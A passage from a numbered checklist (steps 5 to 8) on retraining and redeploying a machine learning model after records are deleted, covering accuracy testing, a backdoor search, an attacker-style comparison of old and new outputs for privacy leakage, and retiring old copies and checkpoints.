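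5. Before release, test the new model's accuracy, including on retained records similar to the deleted ones.
6. Search the new model for backdoors, even if the old one passed the same search.
7. Compare the old and new models' outputs on the deleted records and on a sample of retained ones, as an attacker would. If the difference reveals too much, restrict the outputs or use private training.
8. Replace the old model everywhere the operator controls it, and delete stored copies and checkpoints that trained on the removed records. Assume that outsiders have kept any version they could download.
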